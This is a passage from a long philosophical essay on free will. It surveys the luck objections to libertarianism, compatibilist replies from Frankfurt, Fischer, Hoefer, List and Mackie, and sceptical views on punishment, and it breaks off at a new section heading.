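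Whether Smart's definitions allow a third theory depends on what "pure chance" means. If it means only "not determined", they don't allow one, but we can't yet conclude anything about control. If it means "without reason or purpose", an event could be undetermined without being pure chance. The slug example is effective because Smart has no reason to eat a slug. It would be much less disturbing if the trigger led him to take one of two walks when he had good reasons to take either.

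Van Inwagen named this line of thought the *Mind* argument after the journal. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes him as writing that its proponents conclude that free will is compatible with determinism and even entails it. Those proponents were defending free will, but sceptics have since combined the argument with the consequence argument to conclude that nobody has free will, whether or not determinism is true. Van Inwagen finds both arguments plausible but still believes in free will, which is why he calls it a mystery.

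### The replayed decision

Van Inwagen's summary of the case against undetermined free will, which Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, quotes, amounts to this:

1. If indeterminism matters to free will, that must be because acts cannot be free unless they, or their immediate causes, are undetermined.
2. If a person's acts are undetermined, how she acts on a given occasion is a matter of chance.
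3. If how she acts is a matter of chance, she can hardly be said to have free will.

Van Inwagen supports the second step with a story. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing determines which she will do. After she chooses, God returns the world to its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, and repeats this many times. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes figures that include the original occasion. After a hundred replays, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after a thousand, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. By then, he says, anyone watching would be convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. But the original occasion was no different from the 727th replay, so what Alice did originally must have been a matter of chance too.

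The totals do not have to be nearly equal. If Alice lied in 30 per cent of the replays, we would have the same impression of the next one, but if she told the truth every time, her choice would start to look determined.

Laura Ekstrom objects that the argument uses "chance" in two senses. An event can be a matter of chance because its probability, given the past and the laws, was less than one, or because it happened without intention or purpose. In the first sense, the second step is true, but the third step needs a defence that van Inwagen has not given. In the second sense, the third step is plausible, but the second step is false, because Alice may lie on purpose even if nothing determined that she would.

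In a related reply, which Pereboom quotes, Balaguer says that Ralph is the one who chooses in every replay of his decision about New York. This seems right, if limited. The totals show only that each outcome had a probability of about one half, and the story already assumes that the choice was undetermined. Coin tosses and deliberate choices could produce the same totals, so we cannot tell from the totals which kind of event occurred.

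Shabo therefore tries to do without the word "chance". He imagines a machine, the Randomizer, which uses quantum events to light either a red or a white lamp with equal probability. Clara can bet on red by turning a key. It may be up to her whether she turns it, but not which lamp then lights. Unknown to Clara, the machine's designers have also planted a device in her head. If it activates as she is deciding, it scrambles the neural signals of her deliberation and gives her an even chance of turning the key or not. The device works only half the time, and when it fails, her own deliberation happens to give her an even chance as well.

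Shabo challenges libertarians to say what makes an undetermined choice relevantly different from a randomised one. They can answer that when the device stays off, Clara's choice comes from her reasons, whereas the device breaks that connection. This is a good answer, and it explains why only the first choice is hers. But her choice would have come from her reasons just as much if they had determined it, so the answer doesn't help libertarians explain why a free choice must be undetermined.

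### Two worlds that match until the choice

Alfred Mele has written extensively on another version of the objection, although he rejects its conclusion. It compares possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have gone. Suppose a woman decides at a certain moment to steal, and nothing determined that she would. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out:

1. There is a possible world that exactly matches the actual one until the moment of decision, in which she decides not to steal.
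2. So nothing about her, or about anything else before that moment, accounts for the difference between the two decisions.
3. So the difference is just a matter of luck.
4. If the difference is just a matter of luck, she is not responsible for the decision she makes.

Philosophers call this the problem of present luck because the luck occurs at the moment of choice. Someone's genes and upbringing are also a matter of luck, but that luck comes earlier.

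Kane once rejected the first step by arguing that there is no matching world. In his theory, the effort that leads to a self-forming choice has no exact strength, so he argued that two such efforts could not be exactly alike. Quantum mechanics gives this reply little support. An electron may have no exact position, yet two electrons can be prepared in the same quantum state and then give different results when measured. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji also point out that the argument works just as well if the two worlds are only as similar as the indeterminacy allows.

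Christopher Franklin's reply disputes the steps from difference to luck. The woman had a reason to steal, such as a desire for money, which raised the probability that she would decide to steal and then helped cause the decision. In the other world, her desire to do right does the same for the opposite decision. So whichever way she decides, her reasons explain the decision, and it was not just luck.

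This shows that neither decision was an accident, but it does not explain why the worlds differ, since her desire for money was just as strong in the world where she didn't steal. However, the fourth step also needs support. If a person can be responsible for a decision only when something earlier explains why she made it rather than the alternative, then responsibility requires something very close to determinism. Libertarians deny that it does, so their critics cannot assume it without argument.

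In Kane's example, a husband breaks a glass table that survives in a matching world, yet he is still responsible for breaking it in this one. So a difference that nothing earlier accounts for does not always remove responsibility. But the husband had freely decided to break the table, so Kane also has to show that people are responsible for the efforts behind their choices. One of his reasons is that we generally endorse the choices that result from our efforts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that how a person feels about a result afterwards cannot make her responsible for the effort that led to it.

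Mele thinks people can gradually gain influence over the probabilities of their actions. Suppose a man with a bad temper has a 40 per cent chance of shouting when someone provokes him. If he reduces this to 5 per cent through years of practice, he deserves some credit for the change, just as he would deserve some blame if he had let his temper get worse. His responsibility for what he does now therefore comes partly from what he did before. His earliest free choices had no such history, and Mele relies on a different case to explain those, the boy who deserves a small amount of credit for leaving his sister's toy alone.

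The boy's case is a good counterexample to the claim that any remaining chance removes all credit. But most people would give him the same credit if his good nature had determined his choice. The example suggests that indeterminism is harmless in such cases, but it gives no reason to think that the boy needs indeterminism to deserve credit.

### The disappearing agent

Pereboom thinks his "disappearing agent" objection raises a deeper problem than present luck for libertarians like Kane and Balaguer, who hold that only events cause actions. The objection begins with a woman whose moral motives for doing something are as strong as her self-interested motives for not doing it.

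1. The events that could cause her decision, such as her having these motives, make the two possible decisions equally probable.
2. So these events do not settle which decision occurs.
3. If only events are causes, there is nothing else that could settle it.
4. So neither the woman nor anything about her settles which decision occurs.
5. So she lacks the control that moral responsibility requires.

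The equal probabilities only make the example vivid. Pereboom thinks the same problem arises if her motives favour one option without determining it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) presents the objection as a conflict between two things these libertarians want. The events leading up to a free decision must not be sufficient for it, but something about the agent must settle whether she makes it.

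Clarke replies that making the decision settles the matter, and since the woman makes the decision, she settles it. Nothing settled it beforehand, as libertarians have always said, and nothing remains to be settled once she decides. Clarke also thinks that Pereboom's objection differs from the problem of present luck, because what settles a decision is a different question from what explains the difference between two worlds.

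Pereboom accepts that this is a normal use of the word "settle". When a woman decides to move to New York, her decision makes it true that she has decided to move there. But by "settling" he means exercising control, and in the theories he is criticising, control has to be a matter of causes. Her decision is caused by her motives, not by itself, and those motives were as likely to produce the opposite decision.

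Pereboom says that an agent settles which action occurs if and only if she determines which one occurs (not necessarily by causing it) and makes the difference. He then offers a sufficient condition for settling that an agent can meet even in a deterministic world. By this condition, she settles whether an action occurs if certain of her reasons cause it and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it.

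This condition seems to raise a problem for Pereboom. Suppose Ralph decides to move to New York because he wants to star on Broadway. His desire causes the decision, and the absence of the desire would not have caused it. Ralph therefore seems to settle whether he decides to move, although the decision was undetermined. Pereboom could add that the reasons must also guarantee the action, but then undetermined events would settle nothing by definition, and libertarians would have no reason to accept the definition. Mele also focuses on the notion of settling in his critique, *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (2024). Franklin also argues in *The Limits of Event-Causal Libertarianism* (2018) that Pereboom's objection fails, although he thinks event-causal libertarian theories have other limits.

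Pereboom believes that an agent could settle which decision occurred if she were herself a cause, over and above the events in her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agent-causal theories face a luck problem too. The agent could cause a decision to steal in one world and a decision not to steal in another that was identical until that moment, and again nothing earlier would account for the difference. If God replayed her choice many times, the totals for each decision could look just like Alice's. Agent causation supplies something that settles the decision, as Pereboom wants, but it does not explain why the agent settles it one way rather than the other.

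### When the particles do the settling

Moore sets reasons and motives aside and asks about the physical events beneath them. A nerve cell passes on a signal when channels in its ending open and let in calcium, which leads it to release a chemical. Suppose that whether the channels open is undetermined, and that a decision depends on it. Moore then argues as follows:

1. Undetermined physical events in the person's brain cause her action.
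2. She has no control over those physical events.
3. Someone who has no control over the cause of an event has no control over the event.
4. So she has no control over her action, and it is a matter of luck.

Moore supports the second premise with examples that get closer to the human brain. Nobody controls whether an atom decayed in deep space billions of years ago, or where an electron is now within an atom on Earth, even if people are standing nearby. Particles follow the same laws in a brain, and nobody can find the calcium channels in her own head by introspection, let alone adjust them. The third premise resembles van Inwagen's rule Beta, which libertarians rely on when they argue against compatibilism.

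Balaguer would reply that the decision *is* the relevant group of quantum events. If those events settle which option Ralph picks, then the decision settles it, and no outside force has intervened. Moore answers that this gives Ralph only passive control, like the control a leaf drifting downstream has over whether it hits a rock. Active control would require Ralph to be able to steer the process. Moore also argues that even if the decision and the quantum events are identical, only the physical side of the event has any effect. Fleecy mauve slippers keep feet warm because they are fleecy, and their colour is irrelevant. Similarly, if particles in the brain behave as they do everywhere else, the fact that some of them also make up a decision may be irrelevant to the outcome.

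Moore's second premise is less secure than it looks. When someone raises her arm, calcium has to flow inside her muscle cells. She knows nothing about this flow and could not adjust it directly, but the muscle contracts because she decided to move her arm, and she controls her arm. We can therefore control a process without operating each of its parts. A libertarian can therefore say that controlling a decision consists in the right kind of brain process, and that nobody has to steer that process from outside. If someone did have to, the steering would be a further act, and we could ask who was steering that.

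This reply works against Moore, but a compatibilist can use it too. If control consists in the right kind of process, a person does not obviously have less control when that process is deterministic. Moore notes the parallel himself. He finds that none of the three libertarian theories he examines gives a satisfactory answer, although he thinks one reading of Kane is promising.

### Whether there is a third possibility

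Smart thought there could be nothing between determinism and pure chance. *Problem of Free Will in Determinism and Indeterminism* (2026) argues that van Inwagen assumes the same, because his arguments rely on a "thin" notion of chance. In this notion, the physical state and the laws fix the probability of each outcome without reference to a person's reasons or character, and nothing further explains why one outcome occurs. If thin chance is the only alternative to determinism, undetermined acts are bound to look uncontrolled. The paper proposes that "non-chance indeterminism" is also possible, in which prior physical conditions do not determine an act, but the agent's reasons, character and higher-level organisation still shape it in a principled way. The paper's main example is Kane's self-forming actions.

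The paper also describes an experiment in which quantum indeterminacy affects what a person does. An excited atom emits a photon in a random direction while an observer sits in the dark, ready to press a button on seeing a flash. If the observer's pupil has area *A* and is at distance *r* from the atom, the probability that the photon enters it is about *A*/(4π*r*²). For a pupil 7 millimetres across and 1 metre away, that is about three in a million. If the photon enters the pupil and the observer sees it and presses the button, an undetermined event has led to a human action. The paper concedes that this is not a model of free action, because whether the photon arrives is not up to the observer.

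The paper is right that an undetermined act need not be unconnected with the agent's reasons. But it doesn't explain how indeterminism without chance would work, and the two obvious explanations run into known problems. If the agent's reasons and character fix a probability of one half for each option, the replays will look exactly like Alice's. If the agent also contributes something that no probability captures, the theory has to explain why the totals agree with physics, which was Pereboom's objection to agent causation. The paper concludes that current science neither establishes free will nor rules it out. It gives a good reason to doubt the proofs that free will is impossible, but it doesn't make libertarian freedom much easier to understand.

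### What indeterminism could add

Kane's example of the table, Franklin's argument about reasons, Balaguer's answer to the replay argument and Mele's example of the boy all support the claim that someone can perform an undetermined act intentionally, for reasons, and with some responsibility. But people could also act intentionally and for reasons in a deterministic world. A libertarian must therefore also show that indeterminism gives people some control they would otherwise lack. Philosophers call this the problem of enhanced control.

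Franklin and Ekstrom reply that indeterminism gives a person the opportunity to do otherwise, and that this opportunity increases her control. Kane similarly speaks of "dual control", which an agent can exercise in either of two directions. They give the right kind of reply, because they identify something that people would lack if determinism were true. But their reply depends on the consequence argument. Compatibilists who reject that argument think that people in a deterministic world can already do otherwise in the sense that matters.

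Sceptics accept the consequence argument, so they can agree that indeterminism provides an opportunity, but they object that it provides nothing more. An unlocked door gives a prisoner the opportunity to leave, but he controls whether he leaves only if it is up to him whether he walks through it. Sceptics say that if his motives are evenly balanced and nothing else about him has any influence, an open future leaves him with two possible outcomes and no extra power to select one. A libertarian may insist that choosing for a reason, while able to choose otherwise, just is that power. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, but the burden falls more heavily on libertarians because they say that freedom needs indeterminism.

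### Desert and punishment

The sceptics' conclusion is about the kind of responsibility that Pereboom calls basic desert. In this sense, a person who knowingly does wrong would deserve blame just because of what she did, regardless of whether blaming her did any good or whether people had agreed to rules allowing it.

Pereboom holds that nobody deserves anything in this sense. The *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out his argument against compatibilists that there is no relevant difference between an act determined by natural causes and one determined by manipulators. He uses the disappearing agent objection against libertarians who recognise only events as causes. Agent causation would provide the required control, but he thinks the evidence is against it. He also thinks that we can live well with this conclusion, because it leaves room for rational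 deliberation, morality, a meaningful life and a workable way of dealing with crime. He compares detaining dangerous offenders to quarantine. We may confine people with a dangerous infection to protect others, but they have done nothing to deserve it, so we owe them decent treatment and should confine them no longer than necessary.

Gregg Caruso has developed the comparison with quarantine into a public health approach to crime that emphasises removing its social causes. Carroll (2026), in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, introduces him as a "hard incompatibilist", who thinks that people lack free will whether or not determinism is true. Caruso defines free will as the control that moral responsibility requires. He accepts that people make choices and that society should enforce its laws, but he denies that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Carroll, a physicist more sympathetic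 to talk of free will, finds that they differ more over terminology than substance.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar conclusion in *Determined* (2023), mostly by arguing from biology. In a passage quoted in Rome's *Do We Have Free Will?* (2025), he traces behaviour back to earlier causes, and those to still earlier ones, "all the way down". He accepts that quantum events are random, but he thinks that their effects do not build up to the level of behaviour, and that if they did, they would produce random behaviour rather than free will. He concludes that blame and retribution make no sense. In his view, we should keep a dangerous person from doing harm, as we would keep a car with faulty brakes off the road, but neither deserves punishment.

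Sapolsky's first reason is a claim about the brain that evidence could overturn. His second is the luck objection, and if it is sound, he does not need the first. But the luck objection does not show by itself that nobody deserves blame. Hobart accepted it and still thought that people deserve praise and blame, because he thought they could deserve them for acts that their own character determines. To reach their conclusion about punishment, the sceptics must also show that he was wrong about this.

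## The compatibilist view that freedom does not depend on the physics

Compatibilists agree with Hobart that a determined act can deserve praise or blame. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 59 per cent of the philosophers who answered accepted compatibilism or leaned towards it. Few compatibilists hold, as Hobart did, that freedom needs determination, and most take no position on whether determinism is true. They think freedom is some relation between a person's reasons, desires and actions that could exist whether or not the physics is deterministic. They therefore have to describe this relation and explain where the consequence argument goes wrong.

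### What she would have done if she had wanted to

Thomas Hobbes held that a man is free if he finds "no stop" in doing what he wants to do. Unlike a prisoner's walls, determinism as such stops nobody from doing what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) objects that someone in the grip of hallucinations may do what she wants, unimpeded, and still hardly act of her own free will. Incompatibilists objected more generally that people whose wants are determined can never do anything other than what they do.

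The classical compatibilists answered this by analysing the phrase "could have done otherwise". Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace the analysis from Hume in 1748 to G. E. Moore in 1912 and then to Dickinson Miller, who wrote as Hobart. On this analysis, saying that a woman who drank tea could have drunk coffee means that she would have drunk coffee if she had wanted to. This can be true in a deterministic world, because it is about what would have happened if her wants had been different. The analysis also separates what is in her power from what isn't, since she would not have floated to the ceiling however much she wanted to.

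The analysis fell from favour because of cases like Danielle's. She is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. The analysis implies that she was able to pick up the blond one, since she would have done so if she had wanted to. But she was not able to pick it up, because she could not have wanted to.

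Most philosophers regard this kind of example as decisive. Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, tries to save the approach by adding a conditional account of the ability to *choose* otherwise. Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Fara and Michael Smith instead compare abilities to dispositions. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if dropped. To find out whether a person has an ability, these philosophers hold fixed whatever in her underlies it and ask what she would do in a range of situations where nothing interferes with it. Danielle fails this test, but someone who merely prefers black dogs passes it, even in a deterministic world, because the test does not hold fixed the whole past and the laws of nature. Incompatibilists think it should, so this account cannot avoid the consequence argument.

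### Which step to reject

Suppose a man in a deterministic world keeps his hand down during a vote. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. One premise of the incompatibilist argument is that no one has a choice about the remote past, and another is that no one has a choice about the laws.

Some compatibilists, including John Perry and Cian Dorr, reject the premise about the past. They distinguish the ability to change the past, which would be magic, from the ability to do something such that, if one did it, the past *would have been* different. The second ability is less strange than it sounds. For example, a man of modest means might say that he would have to be much richer to be dancing on the French Riviera today. Dancing there would not make him rich, but he would have needed the money beforehand.

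David Lewis argued in 1981 that a person cannot break a law of nature, but may be able to do something such that, if they did it, some actual law would not have been a law. He thought that raising a hand could be such an act, because neither the movement nor anything it caused would itself have broken a law.

Michael Slote rejects the rule that someone who has no power over an argument's premises has no power over its conclusion. The rule works well in a poker game where Diamond Jim has two pairs and Calamity Sam has a straight flush. Jim has no power over Sam's hand or over the fact that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power over losing. Slote would say that the rule works here because nothing in the example comes about through Jim's own agency. The man, however, deliberated about his vote, so it did come about through his agency, and Slote thinks that "unavoidable" does not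 properly apply to it.

These replies show that compatibilists can resist the argument without claiming that anyone has magical powers, but not that people in deterministic worlds have the weaker abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compatibilists still need to explain those abilities. The distinction between two kinds of ability is also unlikely to change van Inwagen's mind about Alice, the determined prisoner in his example.

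### Responsibility without alternatives

Other compatibilists can accept the whole argument because they deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Their main evidence is a story that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones doesn't waver and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never does anything. Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

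Several libertarians, including Kane and Ginet, have objected that Black needs a sign to act on. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the story presupposes determinism, which incompatibilists will not grant. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided differently before Black noticed. Mele and David Robb replied with a case in which Black starts a deterministic process in a man's brain that will produce a particular decision at a certain moment unless the man makes it himself at that moment. The man does so, by an undetermined process. Philosophers still argue about whether such a case is coherent.

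If freedom does not consist in having alternatives, it must depend on how the act came about. In 1971, Frankfurt proposed that it depends on people's desires about their own desires. A psychotherapist might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on this desire. If it moves him to take the drug anyway, he does not act of his own free will. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to be moved by it. On Frankfurt's view, he takes the drug freely, even though he could not have refused it, because he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by.

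Gary Watson objected that people can be just as divided about their higher-order desires, so appealing to these desires may only move the conflict up a level. Frankfurt answered that a person identifies with a desire when she has an unopposed higher-order desire to act on it and judges that more thought would not change her mind. An addict who has given up the struggle could also meet these conditions, so Frankfurt later added that the person's endorsement must be active and wholehearted.

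John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish *regulative control*, which requires being able to do either of two things, from *guidance control*, which does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates guidance control with Frank Zappa, who is playing the banjo. Jerry Garcia, in Black's role, will make him go on playing if he shows any sign of stopping. If Jimi Hendrix asked for the electric guitar, Garcia would interfere, so Zappa cannot respond to the request. But the ordinary deliberation that is actually producing Zappa's playing would respond to it if Garcia were not there. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person has guidance control over an act if the mechanism that produces it is her own and responds to reasons in this way. Both conditions can be met even if determinism is true.

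Pereboom's manipulation argument is the standard objection to both theories, and a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out its four cases. In each, a man commits murder while meeting all the compatibilist conditions. In the first, scientists control his brain electronically from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed it long before. In the third, strict indoctrination shaped him as a child. In the fourth, he had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so if the first man is not responsible, neither is the fourth.

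Frankfurt accepts that a manipulated person can be responsible, since causes beyond our control shape all of us. But Fischer and Ravizza require that a person has made the mechanism her own through a suitable history. This requirement is harder to apply to the second case than to the first. Mele argues that determinism may not be what excuses the first man. If the scientists' equipment had a 1 per cent chance of failing but happened to work, he would seem no more responsible.

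### Determination in both directions

The compatibilists described so far take physics as given and argue about abilities. Carl Hoefer and Jenann Ismael think the physics itself weakens the consequence argument. Deterministic theories such as Newton's usually work in both directions of time. The complete state of the world today, together with the laws, entails what happened in 1900 just as strictly as the state in 1900 entails what happens today. The state of the world in 2100 also entails everything that people do now, but nobody feels forced by that future state to do it.

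Hoefer used this symmetry in a 2002 paper. Dumitrescu (2023) explains in *Freedom vs. Eternalism* that Hoefer traced the whole problem to an unnoticed assumption that time passes. Many philosophers of physics prefer the "block universe", in which past, present and future are equally real, just as different places are. Hoefer argued that no moment in a block universe has special status as the one that fixes the rest, so a person may start from her own decision and regard it as limiting what the past can have been.

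Hoefer (2016), in his review of Ismael's *How Physics Makes Us Free*, says that our choices have visible consequences in the future but normally constrain only the imperceptible microscopic details of the past. He doesn't call this constraint causation. The symmetry is also less complete than it may seem, because the state of the whole world in 1900 entails Mary's decision, while her decision alone only excludes the states that would have led her to decide something else. This is still enough for Hoefer to reject the premise about the past. His reply resembles Perry's, but adds a reason from physics for thinking that a different past is a harmless consequence.

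An obvious objection is that time passes, and that the past is settled in a way that the future is not. Hoefer now accepts that time passes, and reports in *Freedom from the Inside Out*: Revisited (2025) that he mostly no longer believes in the block universe. He still thinks that physics is no threat to freedom, and he adapts the core of his argument to a world in which time passes and explanation is not fully symmetric. This is harder than making the original argument, which got much of its force from the block universe.

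Ismael shares the argument about time and adds one about laws. She compares the self to a corporation whose executive committee weighs limited information and sends decisions back down, and she takes freedom to be this kind of self-government. Our decisions are part of the history of the universe, and on the view of laws that goes back to Hume, laws are summaries of that history. Our actions therefore help make the laws what they are. Ismael applies this to "global" laws, which describe the universe as a whole, not to "local" laws about how small systems behave.

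Hoefer objects that local laws are enough to create the problem. In a world of charged particles that obey Newton's laws of motion and gravity and Coulomb's law of electrical force, determinism follows from these local laws together with the statement that nothing has been left out. It is hard to see how human choices could help make that statement true. He replies on Ismael's behalf that she doesn't need the claim about laws. She already accepts that if Mary had chosen differently, some microscopic features of the past would have been different. If she is right about this, one of the argument's premises is false, which is enough to defeat it.

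Hoefer adds that Ismael's account easily extends to a world with chance at the microscopic level. Ismael would not regard such chance as an improvement, though. In an essay quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More mishigas about free will, this time in the TLS* (2019), she says that we don't want either the initial conditions of the universe or random events in the brain to control our actions.

### Open for the agent, closed for the particles

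According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), Christian List accepts the most demanding reading of "could have done otherwise", which requires that more than one future really be possible. He argues that an agent can have more than one possible future even if physics is deterministic, because many different physical states can underlie the same psychological state.

Suppose, as a toy example, that ten arrangements of particles would all count as the state of being undecided between tea and coffee, with exactly the same beliefs and desires. Deterministic physical laws lead from six of the arrangements to drinking tea and from the other four to drinking coffee. The psychological state therefore has two possible futures, even though each arrangement has only one. List can thus accept the consequence argument as an argument about physical possibility but deny that its conclusion applies to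 what an agent can do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the person is actually in only one of the ten arrangements. She has no power over which one it is, or over the laws that connect arrangements of particles with states of mind, so it is not clear that she has any power over the result. List replies that abilities belong to the description of people as agents, and that the exact positions of particles do not. Ball (2021), in *Why free will is beyond physics*, defends a similar position by arguing that evolution explains why chimpanzees exist and the state of the Big Bang does not, even if that state led to them.

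Ball's example gives a good reason to explain decisions psychologically, but it doesn't settle whether an alternative that the particles rule out was ever available. List's view also faces a problem usually associated with libertarianism rather than compatibilism. If the same psychological state can lead to tea or coffee, nothing in the person's psychology explains why she chose one over the other. The encyclopedia concludes that the choice looks like luck, even though every particle obeyed a deterministic law.

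### If the physics is indeterministic

In his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, Fischer imagines waking up to a newspaper headline that determinism is true. He is confident that he would still regard people as responsible, and he wants a theory of responsibility that is resilient to such discoveries. To be fully resilient, the theory must also hold if determinism is found to be false, a case compatibilists have written much less about.

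Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, points out that most compatibilists must think freedom is possible whether or not determinism is true, because they are sure that people have free will but unsure about determinism. She calls this "two-way" compatibilism and considers the alternative absurd. An undetermined event in a distant galaxy makes determinism false, but it cannot take away anyone's freedom here, and neither can the fact that it was undetermined whether someone's parents would meet. Even chance during a decision can be harmless. Her friend Alan decides to buy a book, and nobody would say his decision was unfree just because it was undetermined whether he would drop dead before making it.

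The difficult case is the indeterminism that libertarians want, where the person might have *done* something else with exactly the same past and laws. In an example Mackie takes from van Inwagen, Jane is agonizing over whether to confess a lie to John. A pulse in her brain is coming to a fork, and she will confess if it goes left and keep silent if it goes right. Nothing determines which way it will go. Compatibilists have traditionally said that such a decision would not be free, a view Mackie calls Option A. On Option B, Jane's decision can be free, and libertarians are wrong only in thinking that freedom requires this indeterminism.

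Mackie favours Option B for two reasons. First, whichever way Jane decides, she has what she considers good reasons, and nobody is coercing or manipulating her, so she seems to meet the conditions that compatibilists usually regard as sufficient for freedom. Second, nobody knows how common such forks are. Fischer and Ravizza argue that we would have noticed some kinds of large-scale randomness, but the alternatives need not be bizarre. It would be enough if a person might have put off a decision for a moment. A compatibilist who chooses Option A cannot be confident that any particular act is free until someone has ruled out such alternatives.

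Option B requires accepting, as Mackie does, that Jane does not, strictly speaking, control which of the two decisions occurs. On this view, Jane acts freely "in spite of" the indeterminism, much as Alan did. Compatibilists who accept this can still argue that chance contributes nothing to freedom, but they can no longer use the luck objection to prove that undetermined acts are unfree.

Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, accuse agnostic compatibilists, who say they have no view about determinism, of not taking the problem seriously. These philosophers still treat chance as negligible noise on top of a deterministic course of events. Chance is negligible in a laser beam, whose photons are emitted at random but are so numerous that the intensity is steady, but not in an online casino that deals its cards with a quantum random number generator, where one photon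 can affect a player's bank balance. They argue that a real agnostic has to explain agency both under determinism and under indeterminism that makes a difference.

The charge fits some compatibilists. For example, Vervoort and Blusiewicz think that Bell's theorem leaves determinism an open question, and in *Free will and (in)determinism in the brain* they build their account on evidence that the noise in neurons is classical, not quantum. But the charge does not fit Mackie, who accepts both tasks.

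Briegel, a physicist, and Müller, a philosopher, try to defend libertarianism with a model that Briegel helped to develop for artificial intelligence. The agent's memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of past experience. A perception activates one clip, and the activity then jumps at random from clip to clip until it reaches one that triggers an action. If the action is rewarded, each jump that led to it becomes more likely. Starting again from the same state, the agent could act differently. But the probabilities reflect what the agent has done and learned, so each jump is "not an accident" even though it is undetermined.

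This is a good answer to the claim that an undetermined act cannot belong to the agent, but it helps compatibilists at least as much as libertarians. Briegel and Müller concede that the agent would behave similarly in most situations if a deterministic program generated the random numbers. They think that the deterministic layer would add nothing to our understanding of the agent. If so, the act is the agent's own because of how the agent's memory is organised, which could be the same in a deterministic or an indeterministic world.

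*How Much of the Free Will Problem* (Dupré, 2013) combines compatibilism with a much more radical indeterminism. Dupré thinks order is rare in nature and most things obey no exact laws, not even statistical ones. Engines and the solar system are exceptions, and so are human beings, who can impose order on their surroundings. He used to defend a kind of agent causation, but Perry persuaded him that free action only has to be compatible with the *normal* causal order, whatever that is like.

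Perry distinguishes what someone could have done from what they might have done. He could eat the Brussels sprouts on his plate, since he has the teeth and muscles to do so, but there is no chance that he will because he detests them. Hume's incorruptible gaoler could unlock the cell, and is better placed to do so than anyone, but he won't. Dupré argues that freedom requires that someone could have acted otherwise, but not that they might have. In other cases the causal order is incomplete. Nothing may settle whether Dupré takes an orange or an apple, and perhaps nothing settled whether Caesar would cross the Rubicon until he thought about it.

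If nothing settled how Caesar's thinking would go, the luck objection applies to that thinking. Dupré answers that defenders of free will need only claim that deliberation plays an essential part in fixing what happens, whether early or late. They should not insist that a person might have done otherwise right up to the moment of action. Few philosophers share his view of laws, but the distinction between "could" and "might" doesn't depend on it.

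### A promise with a 99 per cent chance

Nora has promised to drive a friend to the airport at five in the morning. When the alarm rings, she wants both to keep her word and to sleep. Suppose the complete state of the world, including all her reasons, gives a 99 per cent chance that she will decide to get up and a 1 per cent chance that she will decide to stay in bed.

If she gets up, every compatibilist account described here can call her act free, because she gets up to keep her promise, would have gone back to sleep if her friend had cancelled, and is glad that promises motivate her. A 1 per cent chance of a different outcome would be a strange reason to think less of her.

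Now suppose that she stays in bed. She turns off the alarm because she is tired and tells herself that her friend can take a taxi. This is a decision she makes for her own reason, though a bad one. If a random event in her nerves had instead left her unable to move, she would not have decided to stay in bed, and she would have an excuse.

If chance makes Nora's broken promise unfree, it makes the kept promise unfree too, because that was also undetermined and also had an alternative. A compatibilist therefore can't use Option A to dismiss only the broken promise as a fluke that wasn't really Nora's doing. A compatibilist could say instead that an act is free only if the person's reasons made it probable. But then the more reliable people were, the less they could be to blame for their lapses, and someone who broke one promise in a thousand would not be to blame for breaking it.

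So the compatibilist should say that Nora broke her promise freely and is to blame for it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports this, because the deliberation that went wrong is the same one that responds to promises 99 times in 100. Susan Wolf's theory also supports it. She holds that blame, unlike praise, requires the ability to do otherwise, since it is unreasonable to blame someone who could not have acted well. Nora could have acted well, and almost did. Frankfurt's theory is less clear, because Nora did not want to be moved by tiredness, but its verdict would be the same if a bad night's sleep had determined her to stay in bed.

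The small probability does affect what we can infer about her from the lapse. If someone this reliable makes a hundred such promises, and the chances are independent, she has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of keeping them all, so one failure is no evidence that she is careless. Hume tied blame to lasting character, so he could consistently blame Nora less than a friend who breaks half of his promises.

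The Nora in the matching world got up. The two women were identical until the decision, yet only one of them owes her friend an apology. On Mackie's view, neither controlled which decision she would make, but each acted for her own reasons, and that is enough for freedom. Some compatibilists will feel that it isn't, and that Nora's reasons should also have settled that she would stay in bed rather than get up. They can say this only if they return to Hobart's view that freedom needs determination, which would make whether anyone is free depend on physics.

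## The view that physics leaves the future open at every scale

In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell argue that philosophers start from a false premise when they ask whether people could be free if determinism were true. They think determinism is false for people as well as for photons, so the present state of a person's brain and the laws of physics do not fix what that person will do later. If so, nobody has to explain where the ability to do otherwise comes from, because the future is already open. The difficult question is how a person controls which of the open possibilities comes about.

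### Three pictures they reject

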